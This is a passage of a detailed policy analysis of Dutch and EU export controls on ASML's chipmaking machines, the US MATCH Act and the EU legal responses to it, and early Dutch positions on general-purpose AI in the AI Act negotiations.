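Servicing falls under Article 8, which can require a licence for technical assistance that may support the uses covered by the catch-all. Member states may extend this to unlisted items. The basic requirement does not cover the minimum work needed to install, operate, maintain or repair a machine that already has an export licence. A government that allowed a sale and later wanted to stop maintenance would need another basis, such as a licence requirement for spare parts.

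### Deadlock in Wassenaar

The Commission amends Annex I through delegated acts, which it adopts under a power that Parliament and the Council have given it. Either institution can block an act within two months, or four if it asks for more time. The Council needs a qualified majority to block an act, so the Netherlands alone could not stop one at that stage.

Article 17 gives the Commission little choice about what goes on the list. Amendments have to follow commitments member states have "accepted as members of the international non-proliferation regimes" and export control arrangements, or treaties they have ratified. In practice, the Commission copied the regimes' decisions into the list. Its *2024 Update of the EU Control List of Dual-Use Items* (2024), for example, carried over decisions from 2023.

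Russia is one of Wassenaar's 42 members, and any member can block an addition to the list. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the members have struggled to agree on new technology. Their talks are confidential, so there is little public evidence of who blocked what. In the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2024), the Dutch cabinet cited this confidentiality in declining to discuss individual countries' positions, but said the problem was most pressing in Wassenaar and in the regime for missile technology. The European Commission did blame Russia's behaviour for the small number of changes that the regimes adopted in 2024, in the explanatory memorandum to its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… of 8.9.2025* (2025).

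Wassenaar still issued a new list in December 2024 despite the deadlock, as the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) shows. More recent decisions in the regimes relaxed controls on some industrial lasers and rechargeable batteries, according to the National Law Review. Members found it much harder to agree on controls for advanced chips and the machines that make them than to agree that old technology had become less sensitive.

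### The White Paper and the Dutch reply

In January 2024 the Commission published a *White Paper on Export Controls*, a discussion document with no legal force. The Commission argued that governments were creating a patchwork of national lists to fill the gaps in Wassenaar's list, and that exporters could exploit the differences. It also thought that a member state without EU backing could come under foreign pressure. The Dutch government had faced such pressure from Washington.

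The Commission made four proposals:

1. The EU should be able to control an item that all 27 member states want to control, even if a regime cannot agree on it. This could happen through an ordinary EU law or through Article 17.
2. Governments and the Commission should have a forum for political discussion of export controls.
3. Member states should notify each other and the Commission before they adopt national controls, not just afterwards.
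4. The Commission should evaluate the Dual-Use Regulation in early 2025, rather than between 2026 and 2028 as planned.

The foreign trade minister, van Leeuwen (2024), set out the Dutch cabinet's assessment of the White Paper on 1 March 2024 in *Kabinetsappreciatie witboek over Exportcontrole*. The cabinet agreed that the EU needed better coordination and was willing to explore Article 17. It thought an ordinary law would take too long just to extend a list. It wanted the Council rather than the Commission to lead the political forum, and it accepted an early evaluation only if this was limited to the shortcomings identified in the White Paper. It also rejected the Commission's comparison with the sanctions on Russia, because sanctions target particular countries while Dutch export controls are formally neutral between countries.

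Van Leeuwen was firmest about power, and intended to hold the Commission to an earlier assurance that its plans involved no transfer of competence. When the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA asked in parliament whether the cabinet was reluctant to give the Commission more powers, the cabinet replied in May 2024 that better coordination did not require any. The regulation already let the Commission help governments share information and write guidelines. The Netherlands had also circulated a non-paper suggesting ways to make better use of Articles 9 and 10, such as regular exchanges of information.

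Dutch parties disagreed about this. The VVD insisted that no powers should move to Brussels. D66 preferred to give the Commission the central role in the political forum and worried that requiring unanimity would let Hungary block new controls on Russia's behalf. The cabinet answered only that support from all member states was important. The two parties now govern together, and the foreign ministry's statement of November 2026 is closer to the VVD's old position.

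Other governments seem to have shared much of the Dutch caution, according to the Dutch cabinet. It told the Tweede Kamer that member states broadly supported more coordination within the existing division of powers and were willing to explore Article 17, provided that they first discussed the conditions. The cabinet said it saw no support for amending the regulation and that a considerable number of governments had reservations even about a partial evaluation. Spain, Lithuania, Finland and the Netherlands already had their own national controls when the White Paper appeared, and France published a list soon afterwards.

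### How the EU got around the veto

On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all committed to controlling additional items. The Commission adopted an amended Annex I on 8 September, and it took effect on 15 November, less than six months after the notification. According to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*, this was the first update to include items that the multilateral export control regimes had not agreed on. These items are numbered separately in the list, as the 500 series.

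Much of the new series concerns chipmaking. Mondaq's *European Commission Revises Dual-Use List* mentions equipment for lithography, etching, depositing thin layers and growing crystal layers on silicon, and EUV masks and their protective films. The series also includes special electron microscopes and tools for testing wafers at very low temperatures. The lithography entry probably covers more than the EUV equipment Mondaq describes. EUV machines already needed a licence under Wassenaar's older entry, so a new entry for complete machines would mainly add immersion DUV models like those on the Dutch list.

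The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) gives its legal reasoning in a single recital, which states that the member states accepted the new commitments "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The wording echoes Article 17, which refers to commitments that states have accepted "as members" of a regime. The Commission acknowledges in its memorandum that Wassenaar had not yet added the items to its own list. On this reading, a commitment counts if the EU's governments accept it as Wassenaar members, even if the other members do not.

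Article 17 can be read that way, since it does not require a formal decision by the regime, but the reading is strained. Until then the Commission had treated the regimes' joint decisions as the source of Annex I, and the 2025 regulation still describes the list as implementing "internationally agreed dual-use controls". Cyprus is also not a member of Wassenaar, so it could hardly have accepted anything as a member. The Dutch cabinet had warned in 2024 that such an interpretation would break with existing practice and set a precedent that other countries would notice. An exporter who lost a sale because of a 500-series entry would have a reasonable argument in court, although judges might hesitate to overturn a list that all 27 governments had supported.

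The EU used the idea again within a year, although the cabinet had described it as an exceptional measure and an interim solution. On 15 April 2026 the member states accepted a second set of commitments, and the resulting update took effect on 20 November. According to the National Law Review, it added equipment for coating and developing the light-sensitive material used in EUV lithography, for making and inspecting EUV masks, and for cleaning individual wafers. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* reports that the Commission again described the commitments as accepted within Wassenaar.

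The two updates also added AI chips themselves to the common list. The 2025 version covers chips with a total processing performance of at least 6,000. This score is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. The 2026 version adds data-centre chips that score between 1,600 and 6,000 and have a performance density (the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92.

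Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That gives it a score of 4,992, which is too low for the 2025 entry. Its area is 826 square millimetres, so its density is about 6.04, just high enough for the new entry. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China to comply with American limits, has a density of only about 2.9 and is not on the list.

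Under the new route, each of the EU's 27 members has a veto, instead of each of Wassenaar's 42. The Netherlands can therefore stop an EU-only control before it reaches the Commission, but it cannot impose one if another member, such as Hungary or Malta, refuses. It can still act alone under Article 9.

Events have partly supported the cabinet's claim that better coordination needed no wider Commission powers. The EU obtained its common controls without amending the regulation, but it did so by reading Article 17 more broadly than before, which in practice lets the Commission list items that it previously could not. Whether that is a wider power depends largely on how the term is defined. The governments still decide which items go to the Commission, and the Dutch cared most about that.

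The weaknesses in Articles 9 and 10 remain. The Commission has made a non-binding recommendation to coordinate national lists better, but other member states still have to inform exporters before they can apply a Dutch control. The legislative reform that the White Paper raised as an alternative has also become less urgent, now that two updates have gone through without it.

### Is export control a national competence?

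In *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2024), VVD members of parliament Kamminga and Martens-America asked whether new controls on ASML would be Dutch or European. Trade minister Klever replied that export control is "a national competence" on which the member states work closely together.

This is accurate for licensing decisions. The recitals of the Dual-Use Regulation state that responsibility for these decisions "lies with national authorities", and neither the Commission nor another member state can order the Dutch government to grant ASML a licence. Klever was also talking about a measure the Netherlands had adopted by itself under Article 9, so calling it national was natural.

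Her answer is wrong as a description of the whole field, because exports are an exclusive EU competence. Another recital places national decisions on dual-use exports "in the framework of the common commercial policy". The Netherlands has its own list because Article 9 permits one, and it decides on licences as Article 12 requires.

The difference would matter if the EU revised the regulation. Taking away a truly national competence would require every member state to agree to change the treaties. But Parliament and a qualified majority in the Council could pass an ordinary law that narrowed Article 9 or gave the Commission a role in licensing, even if the Dutch government voted against it. This seems unlikely to happen soon, because there was no support for it in 2024 and governments guard their security decisions. Still, a foreign government that accepted a Dutch promise based on Article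 9 would be relying on 26 other countries not to change that article.

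## The Dutch controls on chip-making equipment and American pressure to widen them

American officials were trying to stop ASML's sales to China years before the Netherlands used Article 9 for chip equipment. The first dispute concerned a single EUV machine that a Chinese customer had ordered. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), The Hague blocked the sale at the last minute in 2019. More precisely, Reuters reported in January 2020 that ASML already had a Dutch licence, which the government let expire after American pressure. The machine contained too little American content for Washington to stop the sale directly, so Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, lobbied the Dutch government, and White House officials gave Rutte an intelligence report.

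### How the Dutch list came about

EUV machines were already in Annex I, so the Dutch government could block their export without a new rule. It had no such power over immersion DUV machines. In October 2022 the United States restricted what its own toolmakers could supply to advanced Chinese chip factories, and it asked the Netherlands and Japan to follow. Bloomberg reported in January 2023 that both had agreed.

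Schreinemacher announced the Dutch measure to parliament on 8 March 2023, in the Dutch government's *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2023). She named neither the United States nor China. She wrote that the cabinet had concluded from technological and geopolitical developments that more controls were necessary, and that talks with "international partners" also pointed that way. The cabinet's policy had three strategic goals:

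1. to keep Dutch goods from contributing to undesirable uses, such as military deployment or weapons of mass destruction
2. to prevent undesirable strategic dependence in the long term
3. to preserve Dutch technological leadership

A control on chip equipment under Article 9 has to be justified by public security, and only the first goal is plainly about that. The government's lawyers seem to have recognised this, since the explanatory note to a later amendment justifies the licence requirement by risks to public security and mentions neither dependence nor leadership.

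Schreinemacher said the Netherlands would propose the controls in the Wassenaar Arrangement, but she thought agreement unlikely because Russia could block it. The cabinet therefore prepared a national list at the same time. A Dutch decree on strategic goods lets the minister set such controls by regulation, without a vote in parliament. The minister issued the regulation in June 2023, and it took effect on 1 September. It covered the most advanced immersion DUV machines and certain tools for depositing thin layers, which are the speciality of another Dutch company, ASM International.

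Klever widened the list twice. In September 2024 she added somewhat older immersion DUV machines, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. Washington had extended its own rules to these models in late 2023, so ASML already needed American permission to sell them to some Chinese factories. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter by Amuse on X, notes that ASML told its shareholders licensing would now move from the American government to the Dutch one. The Hague regained the licensing decision, but only after adopting a control much like the American one.

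In April 2025 Klever's second extension added measuring and inspection equipment to the control list. It now covers systems that find defects of 21 nanometres or smaller on patterned wafers, and systems that measure the alignment between layers to within half a nanometre. Chipmakers need both to keep an advanced production line working.

### What changed in November 2025

When the EU added part of the Dutch list to Annex I, the Netherlands had to remove those items from its own. Aukje de Vries did so in the *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025), which applied retroactively from 15 November, the day the EU's new list took effect. She also withdrew a second national list, of other sensitive technologies, because Annex I now covered everything on it. Customs replaced companies' existing licences with licences under the EU regulation for the same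 remaining period and value, without requiring new applications.

ASML's machines are now spread over two lists:

| Type of machine | Technical test | Where it is listed |
|---|---|---|
| EUV | Wavelength below 193 nm | Annex I, through Wassenaar |
| Newer immersion DUV (NXT:2000i and later) | Overlay of 1.50 nm or less | Dutch list from September 2023, Annex I since November 2025 |
| Older immersion DUV (NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i) | Overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm | Dutch list since September 2024 |

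Oddly, this leaves the Dutch government able to ban exports of the older machines outright, but not of the newer and more capable ones.

### The thresholds for an older DUV machine

The Dutch entry for the older machines, 3B801.f.6, covers those that use a wavelength of at least 193 nanometres, can print features of 45 nanometres or less, and have an overlay between the two values in the table.

The second test uses the same formula as Wassenaar's entry but with a process factor of 0.25 instead of 0.35. For an immersion machine with a numerical aperture of 1.35, that gives:

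0.25 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 36 nanometres

Under Wassenaar's factor, the same machine came out at 50 nanometres and escaped control. A "dry" DUV machine, which has no water under the lens, has a numerical aperture of at most about 0.93. It comes out at 52 nanometres under the Dutch factor, so it stays off the Dutch list. Changing this one factor let the Dutch control immersion machines but not dry ones.

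Overlay is the accuracy with which a machine places a new pattern on top of one already printed. It matters in multiple patterning because the lines from the second exposure have to fall between those from the first. A machine with poor overlay can print fine lines but often puts them in the wrong place. An immersion machine with an overlay above 2.40 nanometres is on neither list.

The Dutch list also covers specially designed parts and software for the older machines, and equipment that raises the hourly output of a listed DUV machine by 1% or more. Many repairs and upgrades need a listed part or program, so the government has some control over machines that ASML has already delivered.

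### One application from start to finish

To sell an NXT:1980i to a chip factory in Shanghai, ASML would first classify the machine and find that it meets all three tests. It would then apply for a licence to Dutch Customs, which carries out the rules on strategic goods. In the application, ASML would identify the buyer and the end user and include a statement of what the factory will do with the machine. Customs refers sensitive cases to the foreign ministry, and would certainly refer an application to sell a DUV machine to China.

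Officials then assess whether the sale would endanger any of the three strategic goals. They might approve the machine for a factory that makes simple chips for cars and refuse the same model to one that makes AI processors for Huawei. They would have to consider whether the car-chip factory could pass the machine on to the other factory or start making more advanced chips itself.

If the government refuses a licence, ASML can file an objection within six weeks and then go to court. If the government grants one, Customs checks the shipment against it. ASML may later need further licences for parts and software.

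The Dutch government does not usually discuss individual companies' licence applications, so outsiders learn little about how often it refuses them. The clearest example became public on 1 January 2024, when ASML announced that the government had partly revoked a licence for NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i machines, which affected a small number of customers in China. Bloomberg reported that American officials had asked for shipments to stop. The lapse of an EUV licence in 2019 also followed an American request. The Hague formally made both decisions, but it is hard to believe that it would have done the same without the American requests.

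### Did other member states copy the list?

Schreinemacher doubted in her letter that other member states would copy the Dutch licence requirement under Article 10. Few countries have such equipment, so most governments had no direct reason to control it, and no member state had used the article before. There has been no well-documented case since of another member state using it for an item the Netherlands controls, though one could exist without the public knowing because Article 10 works through notices to individual exporters.

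This hardly matters for ASML's own sales, since the company applies for export licences in the Netherlands anyway. It would matter if, for example, a chip factory in Dresden wanted to sell a used NXT:1980i to a Chinese buyer, because the German authorities would have to invoke the Dutch list themselves. The problem disappeared for the newer machines when they moved to Annex I.

### How the MATCH Act would work

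Members of both American parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, in April 2026. Its aim is to make allies' controls as strict as American ones. The original text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), set out this sequence:

1. Within 60 days, American agencies list the equipment and the Chinese factories that the law covers.
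2. American diplomats ask allies to refuse all exports of that equipment to China and a few other countries, and to refuse both supplies and servicing to the listed factories.
3. After 150 days, the agencies either certify to Congress that every allied supplier has complied or name those that have not. They may extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking verifiable steps.
4. The United States imposes the controls itself on equipment from the countries it has named.

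The original bill covered all immersion DUV machines "regardless of overlay", including those outside the Dutch thresholds. It defined servicing to include remote help, software updates and staff training. It exempted existing foreign-owned factories in China, such as Samsung's memory plant in Xi'an.

The fallback in step four relies on a very broad claim of jurisdiction. American law would apply to a foreign machine containing any controlled American content, or chips presumably designed or made using American technology. Almost every modern machine contains such chips. ASML could hardly design around the rule, particularly since its subsidiary Cymer makes light sources for its lithography machines in San Diego.

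An ally could get the American controls lifted by adopting equivalent ones, but the United States would have to reimpose them within 60 days if it found that the ally had materially weakened its own. The House foreign affairs committee's version, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), specifies that this includes weakening them through "licensing administration policies or practices". The Dutch government would still decide licence applications, but it could not approve many sales without bringing the American controls back.

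The two chambers disagreed about the timetable. The House committee gave allies 240 days, with a possible extension of 60, while the Senate's version for the annual defence bill kept 150 days, with a possible extension of 90, according to Amuse on X. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) explains that the Senate also allowed unilateral controls only if diplomacy had failed and further delay would materially harm American security. That condition would give an American president more room to delay unilateral controls.

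By early December the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland reported in Bloomberg's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last senator whose approval was needed had agreed to include it in the final defence bill. Both chambers still had to pass the package, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

Eastland also reported that the negotiators had softened the servicing provisions, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines but would not face an outright ban. The House committee's version also required a licence for servicing, but it expected officials to start from a presumption of refusal. If the final law keeps that presumption, the licence requirement could differ little from a ban.

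### Why its sponsors want it

The American case begins with unequal treatment. American toolmakers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research may not service equipment in advanced Chinese chip factories, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still can, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the MATCH Act, calls this difference "the allied gap". Washington adopted stricter rules first and gave its allies time to catch up, and many in Congress think the allies have had enough time.

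The second argument is about AI chips. Chinese companies bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, IO+ reported, citing the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, uses such machines with multiple patterning to make Huawei's Ascend AI processors. Supporters also argue that licensing factory by factory is too easy to evade. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) describes their concern that a Chinese company could buy a machine for an older plant and later move it to an advanced one. The objection is reasonable because the Dutch system depends heavily on what officials can find out about a buyer.

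The effect on China is harder to judge. *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, in Hindustan Times, cites an estimate that Chinese factories have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. According to industry insiders interviewed for the article, only about 40% of the advanced chips made with these machines are usable, compared with the usual 80%. This suggests that the existing controls already hamper Chinese production. But China can still make advanced chips without EUV if it is willing to waste enough silicon, and more DUV machines would let it make more of them.

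A ban on new sales might also have little effect at first. According to IO+, the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough machines for three years of expansion, but without ASML's maintenance their output would start to deteriorate within 12 to 18 months. If these estimates are right, restricting servicing would give Washington more leverage than restricting sales. The negotiators, however, softened the bill's limits on servicing.

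Critics of the bill expect China to respond by replacing ASML. Local suppliers' share of chip-making tool sales in China has grown from under a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026, according to the Hindustan Times analysis. The analysis also warns that if ASML's engineers had to leave, a Chinese competitor could hire them and take the abandoned machines apart. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China and supports the bill, told Het Financieele Dagblad that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and push the company out of the market anyway. China seems likely to try to build its own machines with or without the bill. The bill would probably speed up that effort while taking away some of the equipment that Chinese chipmakers would use in the meantime.

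### The Dutch objections

The Dutch government agrees with part of the American case. In his 12 May answers to a right-wing member of parliament, Sjoerdsma said that the Netherlands broadly shared its partners' security concerns about uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology (*Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Handel*, 2026). He objected mainly to the bill's extraterritorial reach, because in his view every country is responsible for its own export controls.

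He also made the legal argument that the Netherlands follows the EU's Dual-Use Regulation, so its policy is neutral between countries and it assesses every application individually. The bill would instead require a presumption of refusal for particular countries.

Neutrality between countries is largely a Dutch policy choice, and EU law does not clearly require it. The German controls that the Court accepted in Werner applied to goods bound for Libya. The regulation does require a decision on each application to export a machine in Annex I, and a blanket policy of refusing exports to China would fit badly with the duty to consider all relevant circumstances. But Article 9 expressly allows a ban on items that are only on the national list, such as the NXT:1980i. The Hague could probably match much of the American policy on sales within EU law, provided that it could justify each step on security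 grounds.

The Dutch government objected more strongly as the bill advanced. On 23 June Sjoerdsma went to Washington to see Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, and members of Congress. He told Bloomberg it was "exceptional" for him to take such concerns to Congress directly, according to The Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*. He did not oppose further cooperation on sensitive technology, but said it had to be voluntary. Jetten later raised the bill with President Trump, as RUSI noted in October.

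In November the foreign ministry called the extraterritorial provisions "unacceptable". On 25 November Berendsen told reporters in Beijing that the Dutch aimed to stop the bill from passing, according to Reuters. The next day Sjoerdsma told the Tweede Kamer that the restrictions went "much, much too far" and that the Netherlands would not let others dictate to it, according to *Kabinet over Match Act* (2026), a report by the Dutch news agency ANP on Nieuws.nl.

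The Tweede Kamer then took the unusual step of writing to Congress itself. After a broadly supported motion, its foreign trade committee asked American legislators not to pass the bill in its current form and warned that it would replace partnership with coercion, according to Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026). On 2 December Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" at a technology event in Paris. According to the Reuters account in World Journal's *不能決定曝光機賣誰 荷蘭總理批美限制「極其不明智」*, he planned to discuss it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and his government intended to try to stop it from being implemented if Congress passed it.

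### What ASML could lose

Estimates of ASML's exposure to China differ. Sjoerdsma's questioner said that China accounted for 33% of the company's revenue in 2025, while Zhang gives 29.1% of net sales. The higher figure probably covers only sales of machines, and the lower one all sales, including servicing. On total revenue of €32.7 billion, 29.1% comes to about €9.5 billion.

The share has since fallen. China accounted for 19% of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the company expects about 20% for the whole year. Quarterly figures fluctuate a lot. China's share of machine sales fell from 36% in the last quarter of 2025 to 19% in the next.

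Servicing is a small part of this business. IO+ reported in October that ASML usually earns $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year from it in China, while up to $9 billion in total Chinese sales could be at risk. In November it reported that Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, had warned that a full servicing ban could reduce revenue by 14 to 15% and operating income by 16 to 17%. Based on 2025 revenue, that would be a loss of €4.6 billion to €4.9 billion, several times what servicing brings in. Dassen's estimate presumably includes machines that Chinese customers would no longer buy if ASML could not maintain them.

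ASML would probably survive even the larger loss, since it cannot make enough EUV machines for its customers elsewhere. But China could also retaliate against the Netherlands. In October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen, Beijing stopped exports of Nexperia's chips from China, and car factories in several countries ran short of parts. According to IO+, China has since issued decrees under which foreign companies can face severe penalties for breaking a contract to obey another country's sanctions. ASML could then be punished in one country for obeying the law of the other.

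### Why The Hague turns to Brussels

The Dutch government tells Washington that export control is a national decision, but in Brussels Sjoerdsma called the American bill a "European problem", according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*. The two positions are compatible because the Netherlands can refuse to tighten its own licensing policy, but it cannot threaten the United States with tariffs or other trade retaliation, which only the EU can impose. The EU has two laws for situations like this one.

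The Blocking Statute is a 1996 EU regulation against foreign laws that extend to Europe. It forbids EU companies to comply with the laws listed in its annex, bars courts from enforcing foreign judgments based on them, and lets companies sue for damage the laws cause. It originally covered American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. The Commission can add the MATCH Act to the annex by delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council objects. When Trump restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, updating the annex took about two months. The Netherlands can ask the Commission to add a law but cannot add one itself.

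The statute puts the burden on the company it is supposed to protect. ASML would break EU law if it obeyed the MATCH Act and American law if it did not. It could ask the Commission for an exemption by showing that disobeying the act would seriously damage its interests or the EU's. ASML's American suppliers, customers and factories would give it an excellent case, but the statute would achieve very little if ASML were exempt. The statute also failed to keep large European companies such as Total in Iran after 2018, because they cared more about the American market.

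The EU's Court of Justice has made evasion harder. In a 2021 case between Bank Melli Iran and Telekom Deutschland, it held that a company may end a contract without giving reasons. But if the evidence suggests that the company ended the contract to comply with a listed law, it must prove otherwise. National courts must also consider whether enforcing the prohibition would cause the company disproportionate losses.

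The Blocking Statute would not stop the Dutch government from adopting stricter controls of its own. ASML would then be obeying Dutch law when it refused a Chinese order, so the statute would not apply, and Washington would have what it wanted.

The Anti-Coercion Instrument, a regulation in force since December 2023, targets the foreign government instead of the company. It applies when a country uses or threatens measures affecting trade or investment to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a policy. The MATCH Act closely fits this description, since it would threaten ASML's trade to change Dutch export policy.

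The United States would have a defence under the regulation, which requires the EU to consider whether the other country has a legitimate, internationally recognised concern and whether it first made a serious attempt to negotiate a settlement. American officials could point to the military uses of advanced chips and to the months of diplomacy the bill provides for. The Dutch government has already acknowledged the military concern in letters to parliament, but it could answer that talks with a fixed penalty at the end are not a serious attempt to reach agreement.

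The procedure begins with a Commission investigation, which normally takes up to four months. If the Commission finds coercion, it proposes that the Council confirm the finding, and the Council has about eight weeks to decide by qualified majority. The Commission then has to seek a settlement with the other country. It can impose countermeasures, such as tariffs or limits on access to European public contracts, only if that fails, and a qualified majority of member states can block them. The investigation and the vote alone could take about six months, longer than the 150 days in the original bill. But because the instrument also covers threats, the EU could begin the procedure before American controls took effect.

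The votes are uncertain as well. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), citing POLITICO, reports that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch at the trade ministers' meeting on 30 November. UA.News' *EU backs Netherlands in dispute with US over ASML equipment maker*, citing the South China Morning Post, adds Ireland. With the Netherlands, that makes seven member states with about 46% of the EU's population, well short of the 15 states and 65% that a qualified majority requires. Other states may join, but some of the seven may drop out when they have to vote on countermeasures. The French trade minister said that the EU would "have a response" if European companies were affected, but would not rush to take a position. Poland's deputy minister wanted the EU and the United States to work together on China instead of threatening each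 other.

Their caution is understandable, because defending ASML could expose exporters in every member state to higher American tariffs. A 2025 deal with Trump limits tariffs on most European goods to 15%, and European countermeasures could put that ceiling at risk. According to ABC Color's *La UE pide a EE. UU. que no le imponga limitar exportaciones* (2026), about €22 billion of EU exports still face higher rates, and in November the United States proposed new tariffs on 14 economies including the EU. Germany has an interest in ASML through Zeiss and Trumpf, which supply it, but it also sells many cars to the United States.

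If the Commission takes over the dispute, it will also have a say in how it ends, which is a further drawback for the Dutch government. Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, told reporters that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and that the EU was ready to deepen coordination with Washington. A settlement might include tighter European controls in return for an American promise not to act alone. The Dutch government would still decide on ASML's licences, but it would have invited the Commission into a negotiation about how to decide them.

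## The Dutch position on general-purpose AI in the AI Act negotiations

The Netherlands had its own controls on chip equipment long before it asked Brussels for help against the MATCH Act. It had no comparable rules for AI models, so Dutch cabinets pursued their aims in the EU's AI Act negotiations from 2021 to 2024. General-purpose AI (GPAI) became one of the hardest subjects in those talks. The term covers models, such as those behind ChatGPT, that can perform a wide range of tasks and that companies can build into many other systems. In 2020 the Dutch government preferred voluntary measures for most AI. By the autumn of 2023 it wanted requirements for some of the most complex general-purpose systems but had not decided which ones.

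### From voluntary labels to a risk-based law

In autumn 2020, while the Commission was still preparing its proposal, the Netherlands and 13 other member states circulated a non-paper, *Innovative and Trustworthy AI*. France, Spain, Poland and Sweden were among them, but Germany and Italy were not. Mona Keijzer, then junior minister for economic affairs, signed for the Netherlands. The ministers favoured soft law, meaning self-regulation, technical standards and a voluntary European label that would show buyers which AI they could trust. They expected companies to go further than the law required if doing so gave them an advantage over competitors.

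Industry liked this approach. DIGITALEUROPE (2020), a trade association for technology companies, argued in November for limiting new rules to high-risk uses and cited a recent non-paper by a large group of member states, evidently this one. According to a summary of *Politico*'s report on the paper, the signatories partly agreed with companies that wanted to rely on existing rules and soft law.

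The ministers wanted soft law to supplement existing law, but where existing law failed to cover a risk to individuals or society, they called for a "risk-based legislative framework". They also argued that regulators deciding whether an AI system posed a serious risk should consider how much harm it might do and how likely that harm was, not just its sector and application. In 2020 this was an argument for keeping the high-risk category small. Three years later the Dutch cabinet used a similar argument, that context alone does not determine risk, to justify more requirements.

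The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It sorted AI systems into four groups:

1. systems it would ban, such as those that score people's social behaviour
2. high-risk systems, which the provider would have to assess against a list of requirements before selling them
3. systems such as chatbots, which would have to make clear to people that they were dealing with AI
4. everything else, for which companies could adopt voluntary codes of conduct

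A system's risk group depended mainly on its intended purpose. Software for selecting job applicants was high-risk, for example, while a spam filter was not. This works poorly for a model with no particular purpose, and the proposal contained no separate rules for such models.

Foreign minister Kaag (2021) sent the Tweede Kamer the cabinet's assessment of the proposed AI Act, *Fiche*, on 31 May. The cabinet welcomed the proposal and hoped the EU could set a worldwide standard, but it thought the definition of AI was so broad that it might cover every algorithmic information system, even those based on classical statistics. The Commission had estimated that compliance would cost developers about €10,000 for a high-risk system and that each country's supervisor would need 1 to 25 staff. The cabinet expected both numbers to be higher in practice.

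The cabinet agreed that the EU could legislate on AI under its internal market powers and that common rules were better than different national ones. This was a significant concession, because it would leave the Netherlands less room for AI rules of its own. The cabinet was more guarded about giving powers to the Commission. It was willing to let the Commission update the act's technical lists, but only for a limited period, and it objected to a provision that seemed to let the Commission adopt detailed rules without involving the member states.

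That October the cabinet told the Tweede Kamer that the decisive factor under the proposal was the risk that using a system posed to people, not how technically sophisticated its algorithm was. It said it understood this approach but was still considering improvements to the definition. This emphasis on use shaped the Dutch view of general-purpose AI two years later.

### The Council's text of 2022

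The member states added articles on general-purpose systems to the draft during 2022. Under the Council's text, a general-purpose system that could be used for a high-risk purpose would have to meet requirements similar to those for high-risk systems, such as risk management, control of training data and human oversight. The Commission would later adapt these requirements to general-purpose AI through implementing acts, which are detailed rules for applying a law. A provider could avoid the requirements by excluding high-risk uses in good faith.

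The plan was ambitious on paper but left most of the content to the Commission. The exclusion also gave providers an easy way to avoid the rules. A company's terms of use could forbid using its chatbot to select job applicants, and regulators would then have to show that the company didn't mean it.

Dutch ministers said little about these articles at the time. In a May 2022 letter to parliament, *Raad voor Vervoer, Telecommunicatie en Energie*, economic affairs minister Adriaansens (2022) accepted a broad definition of AI as long as the act clearly limited the high-risk category. She also wanted users of high-risk systems, not only their makers, to register them in an EU database. Most of these users would be public authorities.

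General-purpose AI came up when officials met a panel of small businesses in September. Many companies build their products from existing AI components, and the participants asked whether all the underlying systems would also have to meet the requirements if the finished product was high-risk. The officials could not yet answer some of the panel's questions because member states did not discuss the relevant articles until after the meeting.

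In November, Adriaansens (2022) sent parliament a second letter under the same title, accompanied by a report of the panel. She wrote that the cabinet intended to support the Council's text and that it included most of what the Dutch had asked for. Her examples were registration by public authorities, a right for people and organisations to complain, attention to fundamental rights in risk assessments, and better use of lessons from regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI systems under a supervisor's guidance. She did not discuss the general-purpose articles.

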